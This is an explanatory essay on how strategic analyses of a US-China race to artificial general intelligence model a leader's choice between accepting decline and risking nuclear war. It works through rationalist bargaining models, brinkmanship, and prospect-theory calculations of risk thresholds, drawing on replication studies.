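# How analyses of an AGI race assume leaders choose between strategic decline and nuclear war

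## What decision do these analyses ask a leader to make?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. The United States and China lead its development, and both have nuclear weapons. Strategists have therefore begun to ask what either government would do if it believed the other was about to reach AGI first and could use it to gain overwhelming power.

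Much of this writing concerns what the head of a nuclear-armed state would do if intelligence chiefs reported that a nuclear-armed rival was perhaps months from AGI, and that AGI might give the rival a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would be large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. The leader can accept decline, try to bargain, sabotage the rival's project or attack it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something outwardly harmless. But they allow that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than let a rival gain such an advantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's systems were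 plainly in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds better AI.

Policy institutes in Washington now discuss the choice as a planning problem. In the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who works at the center, recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

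An analysis that offers the leader only decline or war also leaves out milder options, including some that governments already use. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND researcher Karl Mueller raises the possibility that China might be content to let the Americans win and then copy them. He notes that an attack on American AI would then look counterproductive to Beijing.

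### What the leader stands to lose

How urgent the decision looks depends on how AGI is defined. CNAS defines it as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mueller adds a capacity for autonomous self-improvement, which leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armed forces soon afterwards. A leader told that a rival will soon have AGI would expect the rival to gain a very useful technology under the CNAS definition, but under Mueller's would also see limited time to act.

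A rival that has AGI does not yet have a decisive advantage. Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates have expected it to provide: military and cyber power that no other state can protect itself against, defences that work even against a large nuclear strike, economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of power, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. CNAS stresses that none of this would follow automatically. The winner would still have to turn a technical capability into wealth, power and influence, and could fail to. So the leader has to guess both when the rival will have AGI and what the rival could then do with it.

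Strategic decline is a lasting fall in a state's power relative to a rival, without a war. How bad it would be depends largely on whether the declining state keeps a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines to preserve this ability. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that nuclear forces make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy.

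Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how the outcome of an AGI race would depend on whether the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AGI let one country disable every other arsenal, that country could demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. If second-strike capabilities survived, as Fearon expects, a United States that had lost the race would face defeat in proxy wars and could probably not threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. Writers who refer to "losing the race" without specifying which outcome they mean leave unclear what the leader would be fighting to avoid.

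A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be lawful but a merely preventive one usually is not. Writers use the terms loosely. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a future AI capability, which is preventive in the terms used here. A country that has just won the race could also attack preventively, to keep others from catching up.

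### How a strike on data centres could lead to nuclear war

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, criticises mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A conventional missile can wreck a data centre, but according to the essay, neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that estimate is right, a leader who wants to stop the rival for good needs an attack on the scale of a major war. A smaller raid would warn and anger the rival, and might still leave it ahead.

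The government under attack then has to respond. Mueller is confident that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear reply. But he doubts that anyone, including the attacked country, will know beforehand which attacks would provoke one. Secrecy is of limited use to the attacker, because an attack subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

If the attacked state hits back and fighting spreads, and both states have secure second strikes, the conflict resembles what Fearon describes as an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by limited nuclear use, so the side losing on the conventional battlefield can still raise the bid. How much each government cares about the stake matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Fearon contrasts this with intense conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons, which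 resembled wrestling matches decided by size, strength and skill. If both governments believe that AGI will settle who dominates the world, both have reason to bid high.

Nuclear war could also start without such bidding. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state that fears for its deterrent might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either step would make an accidental or rogue launch more likely. Such a state might also mistake a preventive raid on its data centres for the start of a disarming strike, and launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack while it still could. But a state might take the same precautions simply because it was falling behind, so accepting decline also carries a nuclear risk, and the leader is comparing two dangers of uncertain size.

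A leader who orders the strike accepts a chance of nuclear war. A leader's risk threshold is the highest probability of nuclear war at which they would still attack. Views on where that threshold lies, and on whether real leaders have such a definite threshold, depend on how one thinks leaders decide.

### Four models of the choice

The rational unitary-state model treats a state as one decision-maker that weighs outcomes by their probability and picks the best option. Because war harms both sides, both should normally prefer a deal. One reason they may fail to reach one is that the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later, which is called a commitment problem.

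Prospect theory is a descriptive theory of how people choose under risk. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones (probability weighting).

The organisational model explains a state's actions by the routines, information and errors of the agencies that advise leaders and carry out orders. A sensible leader can start a disastrous war because of a bad estimate, or order a limited strike and get a larger one.

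The domestic-politics model explains a leader's choice by how it affects the leader's chances of staying in office, free or alive. A setback that the country could easily absorb may still lead to its leader being removed, jailed or killed.

### Five questions to put to a forecast

Few analysts of the AGI race announce which of these models they hold. Their answers to five questions usually reveal it:

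1. Who decides, a state or a person?
2. Are outcomes final positions, or changes from a reference point?
3. How does the decision-maker treat small probabilities?
4. Does the analyst assume accurate information and faithful execution?
5. What happens to the leader personally?

An analyst can combine the models because they don't compete on every point. Each supports firm answers to some of the questions but is of little help with others.

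| | Rational unitary state | Prospect theory | Organisational | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The state | A person | A leader, through agencies | A person with an office to keep |
| How do outcomes count? | As final positions | As gains or losses from a reference point | No fixed answer | By their effect on the leader |
| Small probabilities? | At their true weight | Usually too much weight | As the agencies report them | No fixed answer |
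| Information and execution? | Perhaps incomplete, but no systematic error | No fixed answer | Often faulty | No fixed answer |
| The leader's own fate? | Irrelevant | No fixed answer | Secondary | Central |

Take an invented forecast: "China would strike rather than lose." Anyone who writes those six words has answered all five questions, probably without noticing.

Saying that "China" chooses treats the state as a single decision-maker, although the party leader, the generals and the technology firms may want different things. An analysis in the online magazine War on the Rocks finds that few Chinese actors are sprinting towards AGI, judging by their public actions, though the company DeepSeek is an important exception. It also finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. The analysis acknowledges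 that secret evidence might show otherwise, but a forecaster who relies on that possibility should say so.

Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with. A China that came second in the AGI race might still be rich, and its missiles might still deter attack. That position could be tolerable judged on its own, but could feel like a catastrophe to a leader who had counted on China being the leading power.

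The forecast also omits the odds of nuclear war. Someone who would attack at a 1 per cent risk might refuse at 20 per cent, but "would strike" could describe a decision at either level. The forecast leaves unclear whether the leader is supposed to treat 1 per cent as 1 per cent or as something much larger.

The forecast also assumes, without explanation, that the leader knows how close the Americans are to AGI and which buildings to strike, and that the missiles hit their targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives reasons to doubt the first assumption. It argues that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. But leaders might still attack on poor intelligence. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how near it is,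 so a mistaken briefing could start the war as easily as a correct one.

Finally, the phrase "rather than" compares two national outcomes and leaves out the person who gives the order. Fearon thinks it plausible that Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about ending his family's rule, or that he would launch missiles if he thought he were losing power. A leader in Beijing could have personal reasons to attack or to hold back, since being overtaken by the United States might end the leader's career and so might a failed attack.

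## When would a rational state risk nuclear war rather than decline?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that result at once. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how wars can still happen if states behave as the rational unitary-state model assumes.

He used the example of two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 minus $20), and both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, if one state would win with probability p, and war would cost it a and its rival b, both prefer peace whenever that state's share lies between p − a and p + b. This range widens as the costs of war rise.

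Evidence that a leader would gain from attacking is therefore not enough to explain an attack. An analyst who expects China to fight rather than live under American dominance has to explain why Washington couldn't offer terms that Beijing would prefer to war. Saying that only one state can hold a decisive advantage is an incomplete answer, as *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, at odds that match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

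Fearon finds two explanations more convincing. Governments hide what they know, and they can't always bind themselves to keep a promise.

### Secrecy and bluffing

If both parties in the $100 example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could give both that much. They could correct the mistake by showing each other their forces and plans, but a weak state may gain by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may lose its advantage by revealing how it plans to win.

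Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of Japan's chances might have given away its war plan. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

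AI projects are easier to hide than armies. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a data centre has, but not which algorithms run there, and developers may keep their best systems to themselves. In a collection by her and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer.

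Greater openness would help if the danger came from secrecy, but it could do harm if the danger came from a promise that nobody could enforce. In the second case, the two sides may agree about who is getting stronger, and the declining state would see how little time it had left if it had clearer news of its rival's progress. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that transparency could backfire by making a country more worried.

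### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods and value both periods equally. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second, and a war would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The winner of a war keeps the prize from then on.

- **Fighting now** is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state.
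- **Peace** is worth at most 1.1. The rising state can hand over the whole first-period prize, which is worth 1. In the second period it will offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting then, which is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1.

So the declining state fights, even though a better deal exists for both. If the rising state also loses 0.1 in a war, fighting now is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. A promise to give the declining state 0.7 in each period would leave the declining state with 1.4 and the rising state with 0.6. But both governments know beforehand that the rising state could get away with giving only 0.1 once the second period arrived, which is the commitment problem.

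The declining state would choose peace if war did it more than 0.4 in damage. If the damage were 0.5, for example, fighting now would be worth 0.9. The state would gain nothing by fighting in the second period, so the rising state would not need to offer it anything then, and peace would be worth 1.0.

These calculations follow Fearon in letting the rising state make the later offer, and the result depends on who has that bargaining power. If war took 0.1 from each side and the declining state made the later offer instead, it could secure 0.3 in the second period, and war and peace would each be worth 1.3 to it.

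According to Fearon, the declining state in the example attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It need not expect an invasion, and neither government misjudges the other's strength or motives. A government that felt sure its nuclear forces would always protect its territory could still fear such a peace.

Powell shows that the same mechanism can produce preventive wars, pre-emptive wars and wars over strategic territory. In each, power shifts so far and so fast that concessions made today can't compensate for what the declining side will lose later. For preventive war between very patient states, his condition is:

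Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If that chance falls by 0.5, as in the example, war is worth fighting only if it destroys less than a third of the prize.

A probability can't fall by more than 1, so the condition fails for any war that destroys half the prize or more. In this model, no shift of power, however sudden, could justify an attack that was certain to start a nuclear war that ruined both countries. A rational leader might still order an attack that probably wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

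The speed of the shift also matters, because concessions could keep pace if AGI added to a country's power gradually over decades, but not if it produced a decisive advantage within months. The LessWrong essay puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at over 50 per cent. Other countries could not then punish it for breaking treaties, so they would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. The essay proposes looking into lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and into AI that would refuse to help its government disempower other nations.

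Fearon notes that a rising state can give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, as European powers did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. For AGI, this might mean sharing the technology, though the rival would have to believe the leading state was not holding back something better.

Powell also describes how a state might go to war without any shift in power, because deterring a rival indefinitely may cost more than one attempt to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

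### Which state would attack?

In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a militarily dominant but declining state is the most likely to start a major war. A rising state does better to wait, since it can fight later on better terms. If there are several great powers, the declining one must be much stronger than any other before it can risk war, but if there are only two, it may attack when it is merely equal, and sometimes when it is weaker.

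If the United States and China count as the only two great powers, either could be the attacker under Copeland's theory. He expects war to be more likely when decline looks both deep and inevitable, so a government that expected to copy its rival's AGI within a year or two would have less reason to attack than one that expected never to catch up.

Copeland finds that declining powers brought on both world wars and seven major wars before 1900. This supports his claim about who starts major wars, but it is weaker evidence about how often decline leads to war, because a list of wars leaves out the declining powers that stayed at peace.

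### Putting a number on the risk

A leader might value today's position at 0, strategic decline at −10 and nuclear war at −100. An attack either stops the rival and restores today's position or brings nuclear war. If the probability of war is p, attacking has an expected value of −100p, while accepting decline is worth −10. The leader therefore attacks if p is below a risk threshold of 10 per cent.

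These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what any government believes. Their use is in showing how much depends on each assumption.

| Change to the case | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| Decline counts as −70 | 70% |
| An attack that avoids nuclear war stops the rival only half the time | About 5% |
| Accepting decline carries a 4% risk of nuclear war | About 14% |

A leader who concludes that the rival's AGI would disable the country's nuclear forces and let the rival dictate terms might value decline at −70. A leader who expects those forces to survive might value it at −10. A technical disagreement about submarines and missile defences can therefore make the maximum risk of war one leader would accept seven times as high as another's, even if they have the same temperament.

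Nuclear strategists have long used thresholds of this sort. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) compared striking with waiting, and the comparison yields a probability of enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between the two.

In this calculation, the threshold depends only on the differences in value between outcomes. A leader who valued the same three outcomes at 100, 90 and 0 would also have a threshold of 10 per cent. Under prospect theory, it can also depend on whether the leader sees those outcomes as gains or losses.

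### Brinkmanship as a competition in risk

In the worked case, one leader makes one decision at a fixed risk, but in a crisis both governments act and their actions change the risk. Also, if both have secure second-strike forces, neither can credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose, because doing so would be suicidal.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later compared the situation to an argument between two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, an analogy retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Neither climber can credibly threaten to jump, but one can edge closer to the drop, where either might slip, until the other gives way. Governments do something similar when they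 mobilise forces or begin limited fighting that could escalate beyond their control.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned this idea into a model. A state's resolve is the highest risk of nuclear attack that it would run if it were sure to prevail by doing so:

resolve = (gain from winning + cost of giving in) ÷ (gain from winning + cost of nuclear war)

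With the numbers from the worked case, if winning only preserves the state's current position, resolve is 10/100, or 10 per cent, which equals the risk threshold. If winning also brought a gain worth 20, resolve would rise to 30/120, or 25 per cent.

In Powell's model, there is no crisis when both governments know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute one backs down at the start because it would have to eventually. Crises occur when each thinks the other may back down first. Both then raise the risk until one backs down or events escape their control. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk and the loser also pays, since both sides faced the same danger.

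A state usually runs much less risk than its resolve would allow. In one of Powell's illustrations, each government thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer would add to the danger but only somewhat improve its chance of winning. So even an analyst who knew that a leader's resolve was 10 per cent could not conclude that the leader would run a 10 per cent risk in a crisis.

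The balance of resolve in a dispute over AGI would probably be hard to judge, because it depends on how much each government thinks its rival would gain from AGI, and outsiders can't observe that. Each government might reasonably expect the other to back down.

Early models of brinkmanship gave military strength almost no role. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added a trade-off in which bringing more military power to bear means running more risk. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) assumes that the danger of accidental nuclear war grows the longer the fighting lasts. A state may then use overwhelming force to finish quickly, and Schram suggests that this helps explain how the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

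By that logic, a leader who wanted to stop a rival's AGI project might prefer one heavy strike to a series of small raids. But Schram leaves to future research whether a larger first strike is more likely to provoke a nuclear response. In an attack on a nuclear power's homeland, that risk could easily outweigh the benefit of speed.

The chance in Schelling's threats can come from accidents and events that get out of control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that it also comes from leaders' emotions, in ways that contradict the rational account.

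### Rational leaders can be badly wrong

A rational leader makes the best choice given their beliefs. If an attack carries a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war, a leader who puts decline at −10 should hold back, but one who puts it at −70 because advisers report that the rival will soon be able to destroy the country's nuclear forces should attack. That decision is rational even if the advisers are mistaken. Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

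Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two people with the same information must reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. If they disagree because the subject is too complicated, Fearon calls this bounded rationality and places it outside the strict model. Much of the disagreement about AGI seems to be of this kind, since experts draw very different conclusions from largely the same public evidence.

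Fearon's own reading of history also counts against the strict version. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should suspect that the opponent is stronger than expected and become less confident of winning a war. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. Leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight, but apparently not their view of who would win.

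### Can the model be wrong?

Critics can object that the rational model fits any choice a leader makes, because nobody can directly observe how bad decline seemed to that leader. If a leader attacks at a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war, decline must have seemed worse than −30, and if the same leader holds back, it must have seemed less bad than that. Ellsberg (1968) concluded in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic, because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

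Private information makes the problem worse. Powell concedes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that when players in a bargaining game have secrets, almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing their own strategy alone. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

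The best reply is that a theory of choice is meant to take leaders' values as given. Powell points out that the outcome of an auction depends on how much the bidders want the item as well as on the rules, and that predictions about nuclear crises likewise depend on the circumstances of each crisis. An analyst who specifies the values beforehand can be proved wrong. A rational leader who accepts a 20 per cent risk to avoid a given decline should also accept a 15 per cent risk to avoid it. Describing the choice differently should not change the decision, a claim that experimenters can test.

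The model also supports comparisons that don't depend on exact values. Other things being equal, a rational state is more likely to attack if its decline will be steeper, its rival's promises are harder to enforce, or the war looks less destructive. These comparisons are much less useful for forecasting what a particular leader would do, because that depends on how bad the leader thinks decline would be, which the analyst has to learn from other sources.

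## What does prospect theory predict for a leader facing decline?

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk*, based largely on questions about imaginary sums of money. Of the people they asked, 80 per cent preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble would cost them more on average.

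The common claim that leaders who face losses will gamble is based on results like this. A leader who must choose between certain decline and a risky attack seems to face the same kind of choice. But when Kahneman and Tversky also offered people a choice between a sure loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83 per cent took the sure loss. That choice resembles the leader's too, since it is between a limited loss and a small chance of catastrophe.

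### Values and weights

In prospect theory, a person first frames a choice, which includes settling on a reference point, and then evaluates the options. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave formulas for the evaluation stage. They paid 25 graduate students a flat fee to attend three one-hour sessions, where each chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. They used these choices to work out how much each gamble was worth to each student.

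The value of a gain or loss of size x is:

value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 measures loss aversion. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain was at least about $202.

People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

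weight = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All four numbers are medians for the students. When c is 0.69, a 5 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 11 per cent, an even chance as 45 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 77 per cent. If a gamble has several bad outcomes, the worst one gets the full weight for its probability. The next worst gets only the extra weight from adding its probability to the total chance of a loss.

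Together, the formulas explain both of the 1979 results. People tend to gamble when a large loss is probable and to play safe when it is improbable. In the 1992 experiment, students took the risky option in 87 per cent of choices where the chance of loss was at least 50 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent or less, they took the safe option 80 per cent of the time.

### The worked case again

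In the earlier example, today's position is worth 0, decline −10 and nuclear war −100, and a rational leader attacks if the risk of nuclear war is below 10 per cent. A prospect-theory leader who takes today's position as the reference point is indifferent when:

weight(p) × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 2.25 × 10^0.88

weight(p) = (10/100)^0.88 ≈ 0.132

A probability of about 6.6 per cent has this weight, so the leader is more cautious than the rational one. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both sides and cancels, so the threshold would be the same however much the leader hated losses. Loss aversion only matters when someone weighs a gain against a loss.

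Two other parts of the theory move the threshold in opposite directions. The exponent makes nuclear war seem less than ten times as bad as decline, which on its own would raise the threshold to about 13 per cent. Probability weighting makes a small chance of war seem larger than it is, which on its own would lower the threshold to about 4 per cent.

| Case | Rational leader's threshold | Prospect-theory leader's threshold |
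|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10% | 6.6% |
| Decline counts as −70 | 70% | 86% |
| An attack that avoids nuclear war stops the rival only half the time | About 5% | About 3% |
| Accepting decline carries a 4% risk of nuclear war | About 14% | About 15% |
| The leader has already accepted the decline of −10 | 10% | 1.7% |

When decline counts as −70, the leader will accept an 86 per cent risk of nuclear war, because he or she gives a large probability too little weight and finds the remaining chance of escape attractive. So loss-averse leaders gamble only if decline looks bad enough compared with destruction. With the 1992 medians, the prospect-theory leader and the rational leader will both accept a risk of up to 25 per cent when decline is about a quarter as bad as nuclear war. If decline is half as bad, the prospect-theory leader will accept up to 64 per cent and the rational leader up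 to 50 per cent. A leader who expects to keep a secure second strike and a prosperous country would need an extremely gloomy view of second place to consider it even a quarter as bad as nuclear war.

Accepting decline may carry some nuclear risk of its own, which the fourth row sets at 4 per cent. In the original case, a leader can rule out nuclear war by accepting decline, and prospect theory predicts that the leader will value this certainty highly. When the 4 per cent risk removes it, the rational leader's threshold rises by about 4 percentage points, but the prospect-theory leader's more than doubles. An adviser who persuades such a leader that no option is safe may therefore do more to bring about an attack than one who argues that an attack would succeed.

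These thresholds are only as reliable as the formulas. Tversky and Kahneman chose the weighting formula partly because it fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and the two lowest figures in the table fall outside that range. They also warn that people may greatly exaggerate very small probabilities or ignore them. A leader who treated a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war as zero would not be deterred by it.

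The units also differ, because the students' losses were in dollars, while the −10 and −100 in the example already express how bad the leader thinks each outcome is. Applying the exponent to them treats them as amounts of harm, to which people become less sensitive as the amounts grow. If the numbers already reflect this declining sensitivity, the exponent should be left out, and the threshold in the original case is about 4 per cent.

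### Where the leader counts from

A leader who has already come to terms with decline measures gains and losses from −10. Accepting decline then brings no further loss, while an attack offers a gain of 10 or a loss of 90. The rational threshold is still 10 per cent, but loss aversion no longer cancels out, so the prospect-theory threshold falls to 1.7 per cent.

Later studies found weaker loss aversion than the 1992 experiment. Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2009), in *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population*, tested a representative sample of 1,935 people and estimated a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.6, compared with 2.25 in the 1992 experiment. With that figure and the other 1992 medians, the threshold for a leader who has accepted decline would be about 2.8 per cent. The other rows in the table would not change.

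A leader might also measure gains and losses from a position the country has never held. Suppose victory would bring dominance worth 20 above today's position, which raises the rational threshold to 25 per cent. A prospect-theory leader who measured from today's position would accept a risk of up to about 14 per cent, but one who already saw dominance as the country's due would also accept up to about 25 per cent.

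But disappointed hopes make an attack more likely only if it offers a way to recover what the leader feels is missing. If the attack could only preserve today's position, the threshold would be about 5 per cent for a leader who had counted on dominance, compared with 6.6 per cent for one who hadn't. Even a successful attack would leave the first leader short of the hoped-for position, and avoiding a further decline seems a smaller relief.

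### How scholars of international relations use the theory

Political scientists adopted prospect theory mainly for what it suggests about leaders facing decline. In *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), Robert Jervis argued that leaders take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a conflict is especially dangerous if both sides believe they are defending what they have. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applied the theory to decisions by American presidents, including Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in 1980, a gamble he took when his position was already deteriorating.

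Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) argues that great powers intervene in distant regions of little obvious value to them, and persist when the intervention goes badly, because their leaders fear losing relative power or status. In Taliaferro's account, leaders measure that loss against the position they expect their country to hold. The AGI case is similar, because the leader would be reacting to a forecast of the country's place in the world.

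Jack Levy, who wrote several of the main assessments of the theory in this field, pointed out that people adjust their reference points quickly after gains and slowly after losses. After one state takes territory from another, the winner soon regards it as its own, but the loser still does too, so both experience a compromise as a loss. If the same happened after a breakthrough in AI, the leading state would soon treat its advantage as normal, while the trailing state would keep comparing its position with the one it held before it fell behind. The threshold of 1.7 per cent, which assumes that a leader has accepted decline, would then apply only after a long delay. A government that expects to gain a decisive advantage within months could not count on its rival adjusting in time.

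These scholars mostly emphasise the contrast between gains and losses. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, found that research on politics had paid much more attention to that contrast than to loss aversion or probability weighting. This emphasis leaves out probability weighting, the part of the theory that most favours restraint when a leader is considering a small risk of nuclear war.

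### Do the original findings hold up?

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They updated the sums of money but kept the choices the same. In the 1979 study, no question went to more than 141 people.

With the countries pooled, 16 of the 17 questions gave the expected result. The original argument rested on 13 comparisons between pairs of questions, and 12 of these replicated. The effects were usually weaker than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices, but a rational chooser would also have made many of these. Choices that prospect theory could account for and rational choice could not made up 47 per cent of the total.

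The reflection effect, the tendency to gamble on losses but not on gains, was the least reliable result. It appeared in 73 per cent of tests across questions and countries, whereas the other five effects, including the overweighting of small probabilities, appeared consistently in all 19 countries. In one of the weaker comparisons, people had no clear preference between the options for either gains or losses, so there was no preference to reverse. Even so, the evidence that people overweight a small chance of disaster is stronger than the evidence that they gamble to avoid a loss.

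Choices may also change in a crisis. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports how Italians answered the same kind of questions during very uncertain periods. They preferred sure outcomes more strongly than similar people whom Ruggeri and colleagues had surveyed in calmer times, and in one pair of questions the reflection effect largely disappeared. If a leader in a nuclear crisis reacted the same way, a sure but limited decline would look more acceptable. But questionnaire answers, even ones given during a crisis, are weak evidence of how a leader would decide to end one.

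People also differ from the average, which matters when one person makes the decision. Of the 25 students in the 1992 experiment, 22 followed the predicted pattern for both gains and losses. The other three gambled in most of their choices even when the chance of loss was 10 per cent or less. The students also showed no general appetite for risk across different kinds of choice. Those who gambled on unlikely losses were hardly more likely than the others to gamble on probable ones, so a leader's boldness in ordinary politics may be a poor guide to how that leader would treat a small risk of nuclear war.

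### Do politicians choose in the same way?

Politicians might be more careful than students, because they make consequential decisions for a living, or more reckless, because politics attracts people who like risk. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with a well-known choice between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme is certain to save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, while others read how many would die, with the first programme described as one under which 400 people will die (as worded in Sheffer and Loewen 2019).

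The researchers put the question to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 ordinary citizens. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these estimates for the share who chose the risky programme:

| | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

Although the two descriptions are equivalent, the change of wording affected both groups' choices to about the same degree. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada. In Israel the estimated effect was in the same direction, but only 29 politicians took part and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the wording mattered there. The researchers also varied how accountable participants would feel for the decision, but this made no clear difference to the politicians' choices overall.

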